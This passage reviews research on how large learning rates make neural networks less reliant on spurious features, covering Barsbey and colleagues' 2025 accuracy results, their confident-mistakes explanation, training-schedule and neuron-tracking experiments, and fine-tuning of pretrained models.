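In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of constant learning rates, up to the point where training diverged or accuracy collapsed. In most experiments they used SGD without weight decay and trained until the network classified every training example correctly. They ran each setting with at least three random seeds and tested on data in which the spurious feature carried no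 information about the label.

The next table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy in each range of learning rates. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but the lowest and highest accuracies need not come from the ends of the range.

| Data | Spurious feature | Majority share | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Parity of fewer inputs | 0.9 | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
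| Colored digits | Color | 0.975 | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored digits | Color | 0.975 | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored digits | Color | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Two digits | The brighter digit | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Digits with photographs | The digit | 0.75 | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Digits with photographs | The digit | 0.9 | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

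Networks with the same architecture, data and loss can rely on the spurious feature to very different degrees. On colored digits, accuracy varied much more for the two ResNets than for the fully connected network. The effect also appeared with other optimizers. With PSGD, a preconditioned method, accuracy on colored digits ranged from 24.2% to 93.1%.

Settings other than the learning rate also made networks more robust. Barsbey and colleagues report that, on colored digits with a ResNet-18, the best learning rate gave 92.2%, while the best values of batch size, momentum, two weight penalties and two methods that modify the loss or the update each gave between 89.7% and 91.8%. Batch size and momentum also change the effective step size, so they are not independent alternatives to the learning rate. The argument that large learning rates are special rests more on compressibility, the share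 of a network that one can remove without losing much accuracy.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes on minority examples. They assume the network learns the spurious feature first, whatever the learning rate. A large rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so its wrong predictions on these examples become highly confident.

Suppose a two-class dataset has q = 0.975, so there are 39 majority examples for each minority one, and the network follows only the spurious feature. If the margin is 1 on majority examples and −1 on minority examples, the minority contributes about 10% of the loss. This share rises to 95% when the margins are 5 and −5.

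This balance of pushes also limits the spurious weight in the theories of Qiu and colleagues and of LaBonte and Muthukumar. At q = 0.975, the majority and minority pushes cancel when the groups' margins are 3.7 and −3.7. While the core weight is negligible, the spurious weight in LaBonte and Muthukumar's one-neuron model, which has infinitely small steps, approaches this point without passing it. A large step can carry the weight past it. At margins of 5 and −5, the minority pushes the spurious weight down almost four times as hard as the majority pushes it up. Large steps could therefore undo part of the spurious learning that small steps would leave in place.

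Barsbey and colleagues support their explanation with a strong correlation. Across learning rates, networks did better on unbiased data when minority examples had at some point supplied a larger share of the loss on a batch. But the learning rate affects both quantities, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

In a more informative experiment, Barsbey and colleagues started training at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 at different times. Keeping the high rate for about the first 1,000 steps gave nearly the full benefit. The effect therefore arises early in training, as their explanation predicts, although large steps have other early effects too. Training for longer after the network had fitted its data changed test accuracy very little at either low or high rates, so the benefit did not come from faster progress along the same path.

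They also followed individual neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on colored digits. At the high rate, nearly all the neurons that responded more to the digit than to the color after about ten steps still did so at the end, while those that responded more to the color often changed. Qiu and colleagues' explanation of how spurious neurons get stuck concerns average gradients, so it does not cover a single large update that shrinks the spurious weights.

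These findings affect Just Train Twice and SPARE, because the learning rate can change how long a network relies on the spurious feature early in training. They also complicate the comparison between SGD and Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues chose the best-performing learning rate for each optimizer, so part of the difference they found could come from the rates.

### Pretrained networks

All five analyses start from random weights. Pretraining may give a network useful core features before it sees the biased data, which reduces the spurious feature's early lead. In the one-neuron model at q = 0.95, raising the core weight's starting value from 0.01 to 0.1 makes it overtake the spurious weight at time 10.2 instead of 18.4. But pretraining can also strengthen background features, so it need not favor the core feature.

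Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on the CelebA portraits. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. The network classified gender, and hair color was the spurious feature, which is the reverse of the usual task. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% and was better at higher learning rates. They report a similar pattern on Waterbirds.

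The gain of about seven points is far smaller than the gain in the ResNets trained on digits, and even the best network misclassified more than half of its worst group. The effect was in the same direction with pretraining and a different optimizer. Worst-group accuracy after training doesn't show whether the network learned hair color first, or whether confident mistakes on the minority caused the improvement.

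The evidence from language models tests the theory less directly. Biderman and colleagues cite Qin and colleagues (2024), who trained models on text of varying syntactic complexity and found that the composition of the text determined whether a model learned hierarchical grammar rules or surface shortcuts. This fits the idea that the training data determine which rule a model learns, but several mechanisms could produce the result, including the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in the compression account. Dragutinović and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which GPT-2 models memorized more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. Memorization could reduce the influence of minority examples, but it does not measure reliance on a spurious feature.

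Finding out which features a network learns first requires measurements during training. The 2026 paper on memorization-guided de-biasing, for example, separately recorded a ResNet-50's responses to birds and backgrounds. An average loss curve is not enough. Biderman and colleagues cite Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who found that smooth loss curves can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which become visible only when the loss is split by type of example. In a fine-tuned language model, a late improvement on a 5% minority could be just as hard to see in the average loss.
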